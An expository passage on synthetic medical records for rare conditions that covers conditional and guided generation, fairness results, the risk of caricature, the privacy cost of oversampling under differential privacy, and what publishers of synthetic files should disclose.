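A conditional generator takes a label, such as a diagnosis or sex, as an extra input, so the user can choose how many records of each kind to generate. They can request 40 dissections, or 4,000, without changing the real records. Yan and colleagues say there is no consensus on whether conditional training produces better records than ordinary training. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* generated synthetic intensive-care patients in different demographic proportions from the real ones, without a loss of quality,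 and found that this could make downstream models fairer.

The strongest evidence for the approach comes from Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained diffusion models on three kinds of medical image. When they used labels such as hospital or sex, they generated equal numbers of images for each group. They then trained diagnostic models on the synthetic images, usually mixed with real ones.

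Their hardest test used photographs of 27 skin conditions, including three cancers that they classed as high-risk. They cut the labelled training set until it had at most 100 images from one sex. Adding synthetic images raised sensitivity to the three cancers by a relative 27.3% for patients from the same source as the training data, and by a relative 63.5% for patients in Australia. In the Australian data, the difference in sensitivity between the sexes shrank to less than a seventh of what it had been. Oversampling the scarce group helped only slightly. Part of the large Australian gain may come from the mix of patients, because the sex that was scarce in training was more common there.

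The gains in the other two tests were smaller. In detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, a model trained with synthetic images and random colour changes was only 3.2% more accurate at an unfamiliar hospital than one trained on real images with the same colour changes, which take almost no work to apply. It was 48.5% more accurate than a model trained with neither. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar source, the average ranking score rose by 5.2%.

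Ktena and colleagues found that adding synthetic images reduced the number of patients with high-risk skin conditions whom the model consistently misdiagnosed. But each training method, including training without synthetic images, got some patients right whom the others missed. The scarce groups in these experiments also had many more images than a rare disease would. Even the smallest skin dataset had up to 100 images of the scarce sex, spread over many conditions, plus thousands of images of the other sex with the same conditions.

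### Steering toward hard cases

A user can also steer a generator toward records that an existing model finds difficult. Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion*, call their version Longtail Guidance. It works as follows:

1. They give a trained image classifier several copies of its final layers, called heads, and train the heads to differ from one another.
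2. They measure how much the heads disagree about an image, by taking the uncertainty of their average prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty of their separate predictions.
3. While a diffusion model generates an image, the program estimates the finished image at each step, measures the disagreement about it, and nudges the next step toward more disagreement.
4. They add the finished images to the training data, retrain the classifier and repeat.

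Suppose one of two heads gives a 90% probability that an image shows a dog and the other gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each separate prediction has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both heads give 50% because the image is ambiguous, the disagreement is zero. The method therefore favours images unlike those in the training data over images that are unclear.

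Hayden and colleagues tested it on 1,000 classes of everyday photographs with very uneven numbers of training images. They added 24,000 synthetic images, about 24 per class. The table shows accuracy on real photographs.

| Training data | Classes with 100 or more images | Classes with 20–99 | Classes with 5–19 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 72.7% | 56.6% | 40.4% | 60.6% |
| Real and ordinary synthetic images | 71.8% | 58.1% | 44.3% | 61.5% |
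| Real and guided synthetic images | 71.4% | 57.7% | 50.0% | 61.9% |

The rarest classes gained almost ten percentage points, and guidance accounted for more than half of that. The most common classes lost a little over one point. The method also needs much more computing than ordinary generation, since the program has to work backwards through a provisional image at every step. If the guidance is too strong, the image may no longer match its label.

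That last risk is greater in medicine. The guided photographs often showed objects from odd angles or partly hidden, but anyone can check whether a partly hidden dog is still a dog. In the chest-pain file, the hardest dissection patients to classify are those who resemble patients with acute coronary syndrome. Steering a generator toward them would produce dissection records with a low D-dimer and diabetes, and the generator's 40 real training cases provide little evidence of whether such patients exist.

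### Where the new information came from

Both successes came from generators that had learned from more than the labelled training set. Hayden and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge number of internet images. For the lymph node images, Ktena and colleagues had 1.8 million extra images without diagnoses. For skin conditions, they also had unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia. They removed images of the scarce sex from the labelled set only, so the generator could still learn from unlabelled images of that sex.

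The X-ray test complicates this explanation because its generator had no extra collection to learn from. Unlike the diagnostic model, the generator did learn from X-rays with uncertain diagnoses, but the improvement probably came mostly from smoothing. The 201,055 training images and five fairly common conditions gave the generator a lot to learn and smooth.

Kulynych and colleagues state that whatever a generator learns from must contain relevant information about the patients on whom the final model will be used. Smoothing can't supply a fact that the records lack. If 2% of dissection patients have some unusual symptom, there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 has it. In that case, copying, conditioning or steering can't teach the generator that the symptom can be a sign of dissection.

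The missing facts could come from another hospital's records, a generator trained on a larger collection, or doctors who write down what they know about the disease. Each source has its own errors. For example, another hospital may see different patients, and the internet text used to train a generator may cover typical dissections far more than unusual ones.

### Caricatures

Kulynych and colleagues also cite a warning from Kapania and colleagues that efforts to fill gaps in the data can produce "caricatures" of minority groups. The language models that Docking and colleagues tested did something similar when they assigned nearly all patients with a disease to the sex in which it is more common.

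The skin images may have the same problem. Among more than 15,000 real training images, Ktena and colleagues found only five that experts confidently identified as melanoma, whereas the generator could produce any number of clear examples. They suggest that such typical images helped the diagnostic model when conditions became more or less common than in training. But doctors are least likely to miss a melanoma that looks typical. Three dermatologists found about half of the synthetic images good enough to diagnose. Their first choice of diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as for real images (54%), but this doesn't show whether the synthetic images covered the unusual forms of each disease.

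*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) describes findings that fake, improbable and even impossible examples can make a model more reliable, because the model has to learn what stays the same when everything else varies. On this view, a synthetic patient doesn't have to be realistic if training on it helps the model do better on real patients.

I think the objection survives this, though in a narrower form.

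Offenhuber's examples, such as computer-drawn faces with random features and lighting, work by adding variety, whereas a caricature removes it. Realism also matters for its own sake when researchers use the file to describe a disease and not just to train a model.

### The privacy cost of copying a few patients

Differential privacy protects one record at a time. If the network copies a patient's record 100 times and the program treats each copy as a separate person, an epsilon of 0.1 per record becomes 10 for the patient. An epsilon of 10 hardly limits what the output can reveal about her.

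The network could restore the promised protection by dividing epsilon by 100, but this would cancel the benefit of copying. The file would contain 4,000 dissection records instead of 40, and the noise in their count would have a standard deviation of about 1,400 instead of 14, which is 35% of the count in both cases.

Conditional generation raises a similar problem without copying any real record. If the network requests 4,000 dissections from a generator that learned from 40, each real patient is the basis for 100 synthetic ones on average. A generator trained with differential privacy can produce these records without further loss of privacy. Without that protection, every additional record gives an attacker more information about the real patients, and attacks already succeed most often against outliers. Ktena and colleagues list the memorisation of rare conditions and the lack of privacy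 guarantees among the unsolved problems.

For some diseases, there may be no acceptable compromise between faithful records and patient privacy. The EU defines a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 5 in 10,000 people, but some affect only a few patients worldwide, according to *S4CMDR* (2026), which describes a catalogue for health records. A faithful synthetic record of such a patient could let an acquaintance recognise them.

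### When rare cases must be exact

Kulynych and colleagues recommend secure computing environments or restricted access to the real records when researchers need exact results about rare cases. Researchers can then use all 40 dissections with their real test results. This takes time, because researchers have to apply for access and staff have to check what leaves the system. Staff can still suppress very small groups in published tables. Researchers can shorten the work by using a synthetic file to write their code in advance, as with a validation server.

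Federated training suits a group of hospitals that want to build a model together. Each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and sends only the resulting adjustments to a coordinator, who combines them. If 25 networks like this one took part, the model could be trained on 1,000 dissections without any network sharing its records. But the hospitals must all record dissections in the same way. An adjustment from a hospital with a single dissection may reveal something about that patient, so the hospitals may still need to add noise. Federated training also doesn't produce a file that anyone can explore.

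A network that does publish a synthetic file can keep a set of real dissections for testing. Outside developers would train models on the synthetic records and submit them to the network, which would report how many of the real dissections each model detected. The test cases have to stay out of the generator's training data, which is a serious loss when there are only 40. The network should also limit how often a developer can submit a model, because developers who kept revising their models after each score would gradually fit them to those particular patients.

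Test patients should come from the place where doctors will use the model. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models that performed equally well for different groups in the original setting did not necessarily do so elsewhere.

### What a publisher should disclose

A recipient can't work out from a synthetic file what its maker removed or never checked. Yan and colleagues set a useful example in their tutorial by stating the frequency below which they deleted diagnoses and the body mass indexes they excluded. For the chest-pain file, the network should publish at least the following:

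- The smallest subgroup it tested, with the number of real cases and the range of uncertainty. If it tested dissection patients as a whole but not those with diabetes, it should state both facts.
- The categories it merged or removed, the limits it placed on measurements, and how it filled in missing values.
- The number of dissections before and after synthesis, if privacy rules allow, and any oversampling, so that users can correct the frequency.
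- The filters it applied to the synthetic records and how many records they removed.
- Any outside source that the generator learned from, such as another hospital's records or a pretrained model.
- The value of epsilon, if it used differential privacy, and whether that value protects a whole patient or only one copy of a record.
- The analyses for which it checked the file, with a warning that other results need confirmation on real data.

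Ktena and colleagues add that anyone who puts a synthetic image in a database should label it as synthetic, so that later users don't mistake it for a real patient's.

Disclosing a deletion can expose a patient. If the network announced that it had deleted a diagnosis because only one patient had it, readers would learn that such a patient had visited one of its hospitals. The network could instead publish its deletion rule, such as removing any diagnosis with fewer than ten patients, and a list of the diagnoses the file covers. A researcher who couldn't find a disease on that list would know not to use the file to study it, but would not learn whether the hospitals had seen nine cases or none.
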